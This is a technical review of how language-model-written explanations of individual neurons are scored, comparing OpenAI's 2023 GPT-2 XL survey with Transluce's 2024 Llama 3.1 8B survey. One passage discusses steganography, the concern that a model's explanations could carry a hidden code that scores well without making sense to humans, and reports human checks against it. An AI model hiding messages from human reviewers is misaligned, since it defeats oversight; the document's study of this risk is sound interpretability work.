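# Measured accuracy of language-model-written explanations of individual neurons, 2023–2025

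## What a neuron explanation is and how its accuracy is scored

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which produces a number at every token. A neuron explanation is a short phrase in ordinary language that describes which texts make a neuron's number large. For example, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" is an explanation of one neuron in Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B.

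Researchers used to write neuron explanations by hand, after looking through many texts for each neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons of the relevant kind, too many to explain this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and to help grade them. The grade, called the simulation score, averaged about 0.15. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues reported an average of 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B. How much of this difference reflects better explanations depends on what the score measures.

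### Neurons and activations

GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by an MLP or feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). Both blocks read from the same running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

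A neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It has a fixed list of weights *w*, which it multiplies with the residual stream vector *z*, and it passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

$$a = f(w \cdot z + b)$$

The result *a* is the neuron's activation at that token. Attention has already mixed earlier tokens into *z*, so the activation on the word "stop" can depend on whether "don't" came before it. In Llama, a neuron's activation is instead the product of two such weighted sums, with a nonlinear function applied to one of them. This product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Choi and colleagues write separate explanations for each neuron's positive and negative activations. In both designs, the activation then multiplies a second fixed vector and the block adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing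 at that token.

A large activation means that *z* lines up well with the neuron's weights. If the twenty texts with the largest activations are all about reinforcement learning, the weights probably pick out something the model computes from that topic. But these texts give only a hint, because they leave out the neuron's weaker activations, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behavior they wanted to understand depended on those. The top texts also show only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did their work, gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make a capital letter more likely or advance a count of sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call explanations of what activates a neuron input-based, and define their goal as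 a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. The simulation score measures how accurate that approximation is.

### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure uses a subject model, whose neurons the researchers want to explain; an explainer, a model or person that writes the phrase; and a simulator, which turns the phrase back into numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact version with all its settings.

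They first collect exemplars, the texts that activate the unit most. They run the subject model over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, record the activation at every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They keep the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to the explainer, GPT-4, with each token's activation. They skip a unit if fewer than 20 fragments show any variation in its activation, so the average excludes the units that activate most rarely.

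The explainer then writes its phrase. Bills and colleagues showed it one token per line with the activation beside it, a format that uses many tokens and is hard for a person to read. Lee and colleagues tried plainer layouts, such as the normal text with brackets around the active tokens. Scores rose when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but the layout made no significant difference with GPT-4.

Next comes the simulator, which receives the phrase and a set of new texts without any activations. At each token *t* it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

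$$\hat a_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

If the simulator puts 70% on 0, 20% on 8 and 10% on 10, the simulated activation is 2.6. Calculating this value requires the simulator's token probabilities, which most vendors of proprietary models do not provide. This is why Cunningham and colleagues simulated with GPT-3.5, although Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4. The choice of simulator affects the score because even an accurate explanation will score badly if the simulator applies it badly.

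The last step compares the two series of numbers. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *â*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages, and *t* runs over all tokens of all test texts, pooled together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, confirms that this pooling matches the code OpenAI released. The numerator grows when both series are above their averages at the same tokens, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Multiplying every simulated value by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change *r*, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the neuron's units.

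### The word "stop"

A plausible explanation of a neuron can be wrong and still score well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that one GPT-2 XL neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high score. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is "the word stop". In the sentence "They stop but don't stop long", with "don't" as a single token, the explanation covers both uses of "stop", but the neuron fires only on the second.

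| | They | stop | but | don't | stop | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are 1.67 and 3.33. The numerator is 66.7, and the two sums of squares under the roots are 83.3 and 133.3, which makes the denominator 105.4. The score is 66.7 divided by 105.4, or about 0.63.

Recall is the share of the neuron's real firings that the explanation covers, here one out of one. Precision is the share of predicted firings that really happen, here one out of two. When firings are rare and all of the same strength, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. The score therefore depends on the test texts as well as the explanation. If the sentence above went on for thousands of tokens without another "stop", the score would rise from 0.63 to 0.71. If the test texts held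 nine cases of "don't stop" for each bare "stop", the same explanation would score about 0.95 while still making the same mistake.

### Reading the number

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. An explanation of the wrong neuron scores near 0. When Chen shuffled the explanations among 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the average score was 0.017. The score is negative when the simulator predicts activity mainly where there is none.

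If a neuron fires on one of 100 tokens and the simulator predicts firing on that token and three others, the correlation is 0.49. The simulator is still right about 97 of the 100 tokens, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the predictions are correct. A simulator that predicted zero everywhere would be right about 99 tokens but have no correlation with the neuron, because its predictions never vary.

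The square of the score is easier to interpret, because it is the share of the variance in the true activations that the simulated ones account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance, 0.61 to 37%, and 0.15 to about 2%. OpenAI described explanations with scores of at least 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior, which is consistent with this measure, since a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance.

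### Which texts go into the test

A random sample of ordinary text would represent what the subject model processes, but it must be large because neurons fire rarely. Cunningham and colleagues score each unit on ten fragments, 640 tokens in total. If a neuron fires strongly once in 10,000 tokens, 640 random tokens have about a 6% chance of including such a firing. A score from a random sample that small mostly reflects weak, noisy activations. Cunningham and colleagues say that random text would be preferable with a large enough sample, and expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation.

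The usual remedy is a top-and-random test set, which combines some of the texts that most activate the neuron with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues use five of each. Choi and colleagues use 20 top texts and five random ones. They include the random texts to penalize broad descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, give another reason for this design. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase can describe all of their activity. A test weighted towards the strongest activations shows how well the method would work without that problem.

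Scores on top-and-random sets are much higher than scores on random texts alone, both for Bills and colleagues and for Cunningham and colleagues. Part of the difference is an artifact, because a simulator can raise its score on a mixed set by predicting more activity in the top texts than in the random ones, without finding the right tokens in either. Chen tested this effect on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with an artificial predictor that assigns every token in a text that text's true average activation. It scored 0.288 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No real simulator has those averages, so the result does not show that GPT-4 scored this way, but it does mean that a pooled score of this size does not prove that an explanation identifies the right tokens.

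Oikarinen and colleagues reached a related conclusion by testing 18 metrics. They took correct labels for what a neuron responds to, either deleted half of them at random or added wrong ones, and checked whether each metric's score dropped. Pearson correlation passed both checks, but top-and-random sampling failed, so the weakness lies in the choice of texts and not in the formula.

### Other scores

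Correlation leaves open whether the neuron's activity, as the explanation describes it, makes any difference to what the model predicts. Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which tests this directly. They overwrite the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones, let the subject model finish its computation, and see how much its predictions for the next token change:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

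Here *m(x)* is the model's normal output probabilities on text *x*, *m(x, n=s(x))* is its output when the simulated activations replace those of neuron *n*, and *m(x, n=μ)* is its output when the neuron is fixed at its average activation μ. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical, averaged over the tokens of the text. E is the average over texts. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the simulation preserves the output no better than the constant μ does. The scale of the simulated values affects this score, unlike the correlation score, because the values go back into the network. Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score the gold standard of the two but note that it takes a lot of computation. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be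 a reasonable proxy.

Simulation is expensive, so researchers who want to grade millions of explanations often use one of two shortcuts from EleutherAI, a research group. In detection, a model reads the explanation and several texts and picks the ones in which the unit should be active. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in the texts fit the explanation. EleutherAI estimated that either method costs about $125 per million units with a small commercial model, compared with $4,700 for simulation. Researchers usually report both as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples, so guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor for detection, though it would be fairly good for simulation.

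None of these scores closely matches human judgment. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports rank correlations with human ratings of the same explanations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Units other than neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. If a neuron fires equally often and equally strongly on ten different subjects, and the explainer describes one of them perfectly, the explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its score on a large random sample would be about 0.32. The low score would be due to the neuron's polysemanticity rather than an error by the explainer, at least if the explanation has to be short.

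The leading hypothesis for why neurons are polysemantic is superposition. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and a layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. A model may need to represent far more than *d* things. If only a few of them are present at any one time, the model can give each its own direction and tolerate the slight interference that arises because the directions are not all at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many directions and appears polysemantic.

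A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it takes an activation vector *x* from one point in the subject model and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^{T} c$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of the matrix *M* is one direction, and the list *c* states how much of each is present in *x*. The second formula rebuilds the vector as a sum of those directions. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to reduce

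$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second term is the sum of the entries of *c*, which pushes most entries to zero. The constant α sets their relative weight. Gao and colleagues replace the second term with a simpler rule that keeps the *k* largest entries and zeroes the rest.

Each learned direction is an SAE feature. It has one activation per token, its entry in *c*, so researchers can explain and score it exactly as they would a neuron. The features are often narrower than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on certain apostrophes and another that fires on apostrophes in words like "don't" and "won't". But the features miss some of what the model uses, however well their explanations score. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the original vectors in layer 2 of a small model, Pythia-70M,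 with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### What can move a score

A score can rise because the explainer writes a better phrase, because the unit is easier to describe, or because the scoring uses a different simulator or mix of test texts. Changes in scoring can have a large effect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the steps of the procedure one by one for SAE features in Pythia-160M. The random choice of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features were more stable than the scores of single features, but even the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text.

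The surveys of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B used different explainers, studied different networks and scored explanations differently. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the GPT-2 XL survey. In the Llama survey, a fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidate phrases for each description, a fine-tuned simulator with 8 billion parameters scored them, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. The difference between 0.15 and 0.61 combines the effects of all three changes, and only comparisons that hold two of the three fixed can separate them.

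## The 2023 survey of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues published their survey on May 9, 2023. OpenAI wanted to look inside language models for problems that might not show in their output, such as deception or reliance on biased shortcuts. The team applied its automated procedure to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron and also acted as the simulator. OpenAI released all the explanations and scores, so other researchers have been able to recount and recompute them.

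### Texts and prompts

The team ran GPT-2 XL over random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Lee and colleagues, who worked with the released code, report that there were 60,000 excerpts and that, for each neuron, GPT-4 saw the five with the highest activation on any single token. Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 excerpts and say GPT-4 saw the top 20. GPT-4 probably saw five, because Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, who reused the survey's activation data, also give that number in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). The team may have stored 20 excerpts per neuron and shown GPT-4 five of them, as Cunningham and colleagues later did for SAE features.

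The choice of five excerpts came from experiments. According to Pichat and colleagues, showing GPT-4 more excerpts hardly improved the scores, and adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered them. Pichat and colleagues consider the focus on the most activating texts a partial limitation, and in their own work they examine each neuron's 100 most activating tokens.

GPT-4's prompt contained a few worked examples, then the neuron's excerpts with their activations on the 0-to-10 scale. Lee and colleagues measured an average prompt length of 2,338 tokens.

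The team scored the explanation on ten excerpts that GPT-4 had not seen when writing it, five from the neuron's top-activating texts and five chosen at random. In the format that Chen describes, the simulator's prompt contains the explanation, three worked examples and the whole test excerpt, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A single pass through the model produces predictions for all 64 tokens. GPT-4 reads from left to right, so its prediction at a token can depend only on the text up to that point. The same limit applied to GPT-2 XL when it computed the activation. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens make 640 predictions per neuron, or nearly 200 million for the whole survey.

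Five random texts are few, and some mistakes will almost never show up in them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that says "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. This costs it nothing unless "2001" appears somewhere in the test, and if a share *p* of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

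$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake this way, and otherwise the explanation can still get a perfect score.

### The distribution of scores

Pichat and colleagues report an average score of 0.15. The 400 neurons that Chen re-examined had a similar average, 0.160. Recalculating the correlations from GPT-4's stored predictions reproduced every published score to within rounding error.

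A few neurons scored far above the average. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is better than about 98.5% of the neurons in the survey, which leaves about 4,600 above it. If those neurons average 0.8, removing them would lower the overall average only from 0.15 to 0.14. The low average therefore fairly describes the other neurons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

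Scores also declined with depth. When Lee and colleagues selected the 1,000 best-explained neurons for their own experiments, they found that most were in the first few layers. In layer 10, still within the first quarter of the network, the average score was 0.147. But each of the 48 layers had at least 20 neurons with scores above 0.35, because Lee and colleagues also drew that many from every layer.

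One possible reason for the decline is that early and late layers respond to different things. Pichat and colleagues cite earlier research in which the first layers of language models were more sensitive to the form of individual words, and later layers to syntax and meaning. A category of words is easy to name in a short phrase and easy for a simulator to apply token by token. A neuron that tracks the mood of a paragraph, for instance, might be active on tokens that have nothing in common.

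### How many neurons scored at least 0.8

OpenAI reported finding "over 1,000" neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or just under 0.6% of the total, and randomly sampled 300 of them for their own tests.

The figures of 1,700 and over 1,000 are compatible, but 1,700 is more exact. OpenAI's wording gives only a loose lower bound, which Pichat and colleagues repeated as if it were the count.

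### What the neurons respond to

OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. For example, the explanations that Huang and colleagues took from the group scoring at least 0.8 include "days of the week", "color-related words", "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" and four-digit years. The token alone is usually enough to decide whether each of these explanations applies.

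The team also found neurons that depend on context, and Pichat and colleagues describe several. One responds to "had" only where the sentence is about how things might have gone differently. Another responds to "together" when it follows "get". A third activates when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Others activate wherever a particular word, such as "from", is likely to come next. GPT-4 failed to explain many of the neurons the researchers found interesting.

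GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, naming a general category where a narrower one would have fitted the neuron better, as with the "don't stop" neuron. The test could easily miss this fault, so high-scoring explanations may be too broad more often than their scores suggest.

### Comparison with a token lookup table

If most well-explained neurons respond to particular words, a list of words might predict their activations as well as GPT-4 does. Bills and colleagues tested this with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. As a simulator, the table predicts that average every time the token appears, regardless of the surrounding words.

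Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on a quarter of all occurrences of "stop" and never on anything else. The table predicts the same value at every "stop" and zero at all other tokens. It covers all of the neuron's firings, but only a quarter of its nonzero predictions are right, so its score on a large sample is about 0.5 (the square root of 1 times 1/4). An explanation that correctly states when "stop" counts could score close to 1. The gap between the two scores shows how much the explanation captures about context. If an explanation scores below the table, either its wording or the simulator's use of it has lost information available from single tokens.

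For a further comparison, the team had GPT-4 write an explanation from the top entries of the table without seeing any text. They also used the tables to search for interesting neurons. Dan Mossing found many by comparing neurons with the token baselines, including several that respond to similes.

### Human explanations and human judges

The researchers paid contractors to write their own explanations. OpenAI says these were better than GPT-4's, but Pichat and colleagues report that they also scored low, so GPT-4's weakness as an explainer accounts for only part of the low scores. Better explanations of the same neurons may still be possible, because people are not necessarily the best explainers and a contractor with limited time may miss what a specialist would find. Bills and colleagues got higher scores by having GPT-4 revise its explanations, and they found that more capable explainers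 scored higher.

They also built artificial test cases called neuron puzzles. For each puzzle, a researcher made up a pattern of activations to match an interesting rule, so a correct explanation was certain to exist. Lee and colleagues later used a set of 19 puzzles. Puzzles avoid the problem that a real neuron may have no simple description. But because a person had to think of each rule first, puzzles are probably easier to put into words than real neurons.

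An explanation that one language model writes for another might predict activations well without making sense to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary text. To check for it, the team asked people to compare explanations and found that they preferred those with higher scores. This makes it unlikely that high scores came mainly from a hidden code. It is weaker evidence that the preferred explanations were accurate, because a judge who looks at a neuron's top texts can miss that an explanation is too broad for the same reason the test can.

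The team also compared simulation scores with ablation scores and found that they matched reasonably well. Atkinson and Feucht still consider the lack of interventions in the survey itself a weakness. The match supports using correlation to rank explanations, but it does not show how any particular neuron affects the model's output.

### Larger subject models

Bills and colleagues repeated the procedure on subject models of different sizes, and the scores were sharply lower for larger models. This was bad news for OpenAI, which hoped eventually to interpret its largest models and detect safety problems in them.

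OpenAI suggested that later layers might be the reason average explanation scores fall as models grow. Larger models in a family usually have more layers, so if neurons become harder to explain with depth, the average will fall even if nothing else changes. But larger models also have more neurons per layer and have learned more about language, and some of what they have learned may be hard to describe briefly.

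The two accounts predict different scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only 32 layers. If size itself makes neurons harder to explain, its neurons should score below 0.15 under the 2023 procedure. If depth makes them harder to explain, they could score 0.15 or higher. Neither account predicts a rise to 0.61, but the trend comes from one family of models and may not hold for a network with a different design.

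### Why the scores were low

OpenAI offered several reasons for the low scores. A neuron could be polysemantic or represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Either would be hard to capture in the short explanations the method requires. The simulator was another possible cause. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulation improved with model size but had not reached human performance, so some good explanations probably got low scores because GPT-4 applied them badly.

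The survey produced one number per neuron, and very different causes can lead to the same number. Take a neuron that responds to 14 unrelated subjects, all equally often and equally strongly, and suppose GPT-4 describes one of them perfectly. Each of the five top texts in the test contains one firing, on a subject drawn at random, and the five random texts contain none. The chance that the described subject is missing from all five top texts is

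$$\left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)^5 \approx 0.69$$

In that case the simulator predicts nothing and the score counts as zero. There is a 27% chance that the subject appears exactly once, which gives a score of about 0.45, and a 4% chance of a higher score. The average score over many such neurons is about 0.15.

A neuron that responds to only one subject and has a perfect explanation can score just as low if the simulator is poor. If the neuron again fires on five of the 640 test tokens, and the simulator marks those five plus about 160 on which the neuron does not fire, the score is again 0.15. The explanation is not at fault here, unlike in the first example, where it left out most of what the neuron does. The two problems would produce different score distributions, since polysemantic neurons like the one in the first example would mostly score zero, with a few scoring much higher. In real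 neurons, however, both problems may occur together.

Human explanations were better than the model's but still scored low, which suggests that the explainer was not the only cause of the low scores. The cause could also be the neurons or the simulator, since a weak simulator would lower the scores of human explanations too. There was some evidence that the neurons were the larger problem. When the team replaced the neurons of layer 10 with directions tuned to be easy to explain, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718, although the tuning optimized the score itself.

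The survey also could not distinguish polysemantic neurons from neurons that represent a single unnamed concept or neurons that need a longer description. A short phrase will score poorly on all three, no matter who writes it or how well the simulator applies it. Longer explanations could list the subjects a polysemantic neuron responds to or spell out a complicated rule, but they might not help with a concept that people do not understand.

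## The 2024 survey of Llama 3.1 8B with a fine-tuned explainer

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, published their survey on October 23, 2024, 17 months after OpenAI's. They needed the explanations for a tool that lets users search in plain words for the neurons behind a model's answer, then strengthen or suppress whole groups of them. The search can only find neurons that have descriptions, so the lab wanted a cheap way to describe all of them.

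The subject model is the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained to answer users in conversation. It has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each. The survey needed 917,504 explanations because each neuron's positive and negative activations were explained separately.

### Texts and exemplars

The texts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and from a 10-billion-token portion of the web collection FineWeb. Llama learned from web text before Meta turned it into a chat model, and some neurons may respond mainly to one kind of text. Each text had up to 95 tokens, the first 30 of which were the standard preamble that Llama's chat format puts before a user's first message. The web excerpts got the same preamble, followed by 65 tokens from a single page, so Llama processed them as if a user had typed them.

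Choi and colleagues split the texts into three equal parts: training, validation and test. They took the explainer's exemplars from the training part, used the validation part to choose among candidate explanations, and reserved the test part for a final check. Within each part, they ranked the texts by the neuron's most extreme activation on any single token, once for positive activations and once for negative ones.

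The two sides come from the product of weighted sums that gives a Llama neuron's activation:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum works roughly as a switch. The second sum sets the sign. If the first sum is 5, the activation is 14.9 when the second is 3 and −14.9 when the second is −3. If the first sum is −5, the activation is only about 0.1 in size for either value of the second.

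This may be why the two sides of a neuron were often related. One neuron has its lowest activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest that mention Portland and Puget Sound. Its highest activations are on texts that mention the eastern Sierra or the East Coast, and on one with a timestamp that matches US Eastern time. A single phrase for both sides would have to explain the contrast as well as the subject. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also describes the two sides separately, and labels a neuron with the description that matches the sign of its activation.

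### Many candidates for each neuron

The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Its prompt contained instructions, one worked example from the 19 neuron puzzles of Bills and colleagues, and 10 to 20 exemplars. The prompt marked the most active tokens with double curly braces instead of listing activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote many candidate explanations for each side of a neuron. Choi and colleagues varied the exemplars and the puzzle between candidates so that the explanations would differ, then kept the candidate with the highest simulation score.

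Neuron 8,883 in the last layer shows how much the candidates can differ. Its top texts include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Five candidates for its positive side scored as follows:

| Candidate explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB', 'CAB', 'aty', 'НАБ', 'EB'" | 0.86 |
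| "tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially 'A', 'B'" | 0.28 |
| "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" | 0.08 |
| "activation occurs on specific delimited terms", mainly technical ones | 0.04 |
| "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" | 0.01 |

The neuron appears to respond to the letters "ab" in several languages, in both Latin and Cyrillic script. The explanation about stability probably comes from words such as the Italian "stabilito", which contain those letters. The one about delimited terms seems to describe the braces in the prompt.

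The five scores average 0.25, so a single candidate would usually have given this neuron a poor explanation. If each candidate has a one-in-five chance of being good, the probability that at least one of 25 is good is

$$1 - 0.8^{25} \approx 0.996$$

Sampling can therefore make up for an explainer that usually fails, as long as the simulator recognizes the good candidate.

### The fine-tuned simulator

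Scoring 25 candidates for each of 917,504 neuron sides means scoring about 23 million explanations, each on 25 texts. Bills and colleagues' simulator was too slow for this. It needed a long prompt with a placeholder for every activation, and only a large model could do the task from a prompt alone. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the task. The fine-tuned model reads an explanation followed by ordinary text and predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token.

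The training data should ideally have paired accurate explanations with real activations. But accurate explanations were what the simulator was supposed to find, so the team trained it in two stages:

1. For the first simulator, they took 2,109 neurons and paired each of the 25 validation texts for each side with a randomly chosen candidate, good or bad. This gave about 105,000 pairs.
2. For the second, they took 2,000 new neurons and used the first simulator to rank the candidates. They paired the best candidate for each side with five of its 25 texts, which gave about 20,000 pairs.

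The second simulator scored the explanations in the database. The first set included 109 neurons with candidate explanations that mentioned the special markers of Llama's chat format. The simulator could not score these explanations at first because its tokenizer reserves the same markers, so the team added four substitutes to its vocabulary.

This training made scoring practical, but it may have taught the simulator to predict activations without using the explanation. If most random candidates are as poor as the lower four in the table, the first simulator could reduce its errors by learning which tokens tend to activate neurons in general. This is plausible because Chen reports that a small scorer trained on stored texts for SAE features kept 83% of its score when its training included no explanations. That figure does not apply directly to the Llama simulator, because the SAE texts nearly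 always had the strongest activation in the middle, a cue that the Llama texts lack.

The simulator also started as a copy of the subject model, so before fine-tuning it contained the neurons whose activations it was to predict. It cannot have memorized most of them, since it trained on only about 4,000 of the 458,752. Choi and colleagues warn that it could still learn links between wordings and patterns of activity that people cannot interpret, and so give high scores to explanations that are less clear to human readers. They suggest training future simulators on the activations that people would predict from an explanation.

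### Which explainer wrote the database

The project used three explainers, each trained on the output of the one before it.

| Explainer | Training examples | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | None | 50 candidates for each side of 2,000 neurons |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | The best of those 50 for each side | 25 candidates for each side of all 458,752 neurons |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Database explanations of 8,000 neurons | Explanations for comparison on a sample of neurons |

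The published database contains the best of the 25 candidate explanations that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote for each side. GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned through a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate selected outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself. It learned to write the kind of explanation that had previously required a search through 50 candidates.

The fine-tuned Llama model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Transluce still used GPT-4o-mini for the database because it could get explanations faster through OpenAI's service than from its own GPUs. By the end of October 2024, it had posted the Llama explainer and the simulator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That explainer is a successor to the model used for the database, so it may give different explanations for the same neurons.

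### Cost and later use

The 23 million candidates cost $15,951 to write. The average prompt had about 2,200 tokens and the average explanation about 26. Scoring took 2,891 GPU hours and cost another $5,174. The total is about $0.046 per neuron, or half that per explanation. It does not include running Llama over the texts to find exemplars, or training the simulator and explainers.

A human expert on the same project needed about 3.6 minutes for one side of a neuron. At that speed, all 917,504 sides would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work.

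*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used the system to study how the model handles ethical questions. The system can group neurons with similar descriptions and give each group a title that summarizes them, but no one has scored these titles against any neuron's activations. High simulation scores for the neurons in a group therefore do not mean that the group's title is accurate.

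Other projects have since worked with neurons on a similar or larger scale. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models in a November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

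### Scores by layer

The average score for Llama neurons in the database falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, although OpenAI had suggested that later layers are harder to explain. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, most of the best-explained neurons were in the first few layers.

The explainer probably does not cause this pattern, since Choi and colleagues found a similar curve for all three explainers on 2,000 random neurons. They used the same simulator throughout, however, so neurons in the middle layers could be harder to describe, or their descriptions could be harder for this simulator to apply. The recovery in later layers could be related to their role in choosing the next token. Some neurons there may respond to spelling, as neuron 8,883 does, and a list of word fragments is easy to apply.

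In the 2023 survey, the most common scores in most layers of GPT-2 XL were close to 0, whereas in Llama they are close to 0.5 or higher. Llama's higher average therefore does not come from a small group of exceptional neurons.

The scores in layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, 30 and 31, have distributions with two peaks, so a layer's average can be misleading. For example, if half the neurons scored around 0.3 and the other half around 0.8, the average would be 0.55, although hardly any neuron scored close to that. The two peaks could come from a mixture of single-subject and polysemantic neurons, or from a simulator that handles some kinds of explanation well and others badly.

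These results are slightly too high because they come from the same 25 validation texts that Choi and colleagues used to choose the best candidate explanations. A candidate can score best partly because it happens to suit those texts. For 100 random neurons, they rescored the chosen explanations on the test texts and found an average difference of 0.04. They did not rescore the whole database because that would have taken another 116 GPU hours.

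### The comparison with a human expert

The 0.61 figure comes from a comparison on 100 random neurons, not from the whole database. Four people first wrote explanations for a few neurons, and the one who scored consistently higher, an author of the study, then explained all 100. For each neuron, the team picked the positive or negative side at random. This expert saw the same set of exemplars that the explainer drew on, but not the explainer's answers.

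The expert could score an explanation on the validation texts and then revise it, and wrote an average of 3.01 versions per neuron. The work took six hours. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer wrote 25 candidates per neuron. For both, the team chose the version with the highest validation score and scored it on the test texts.

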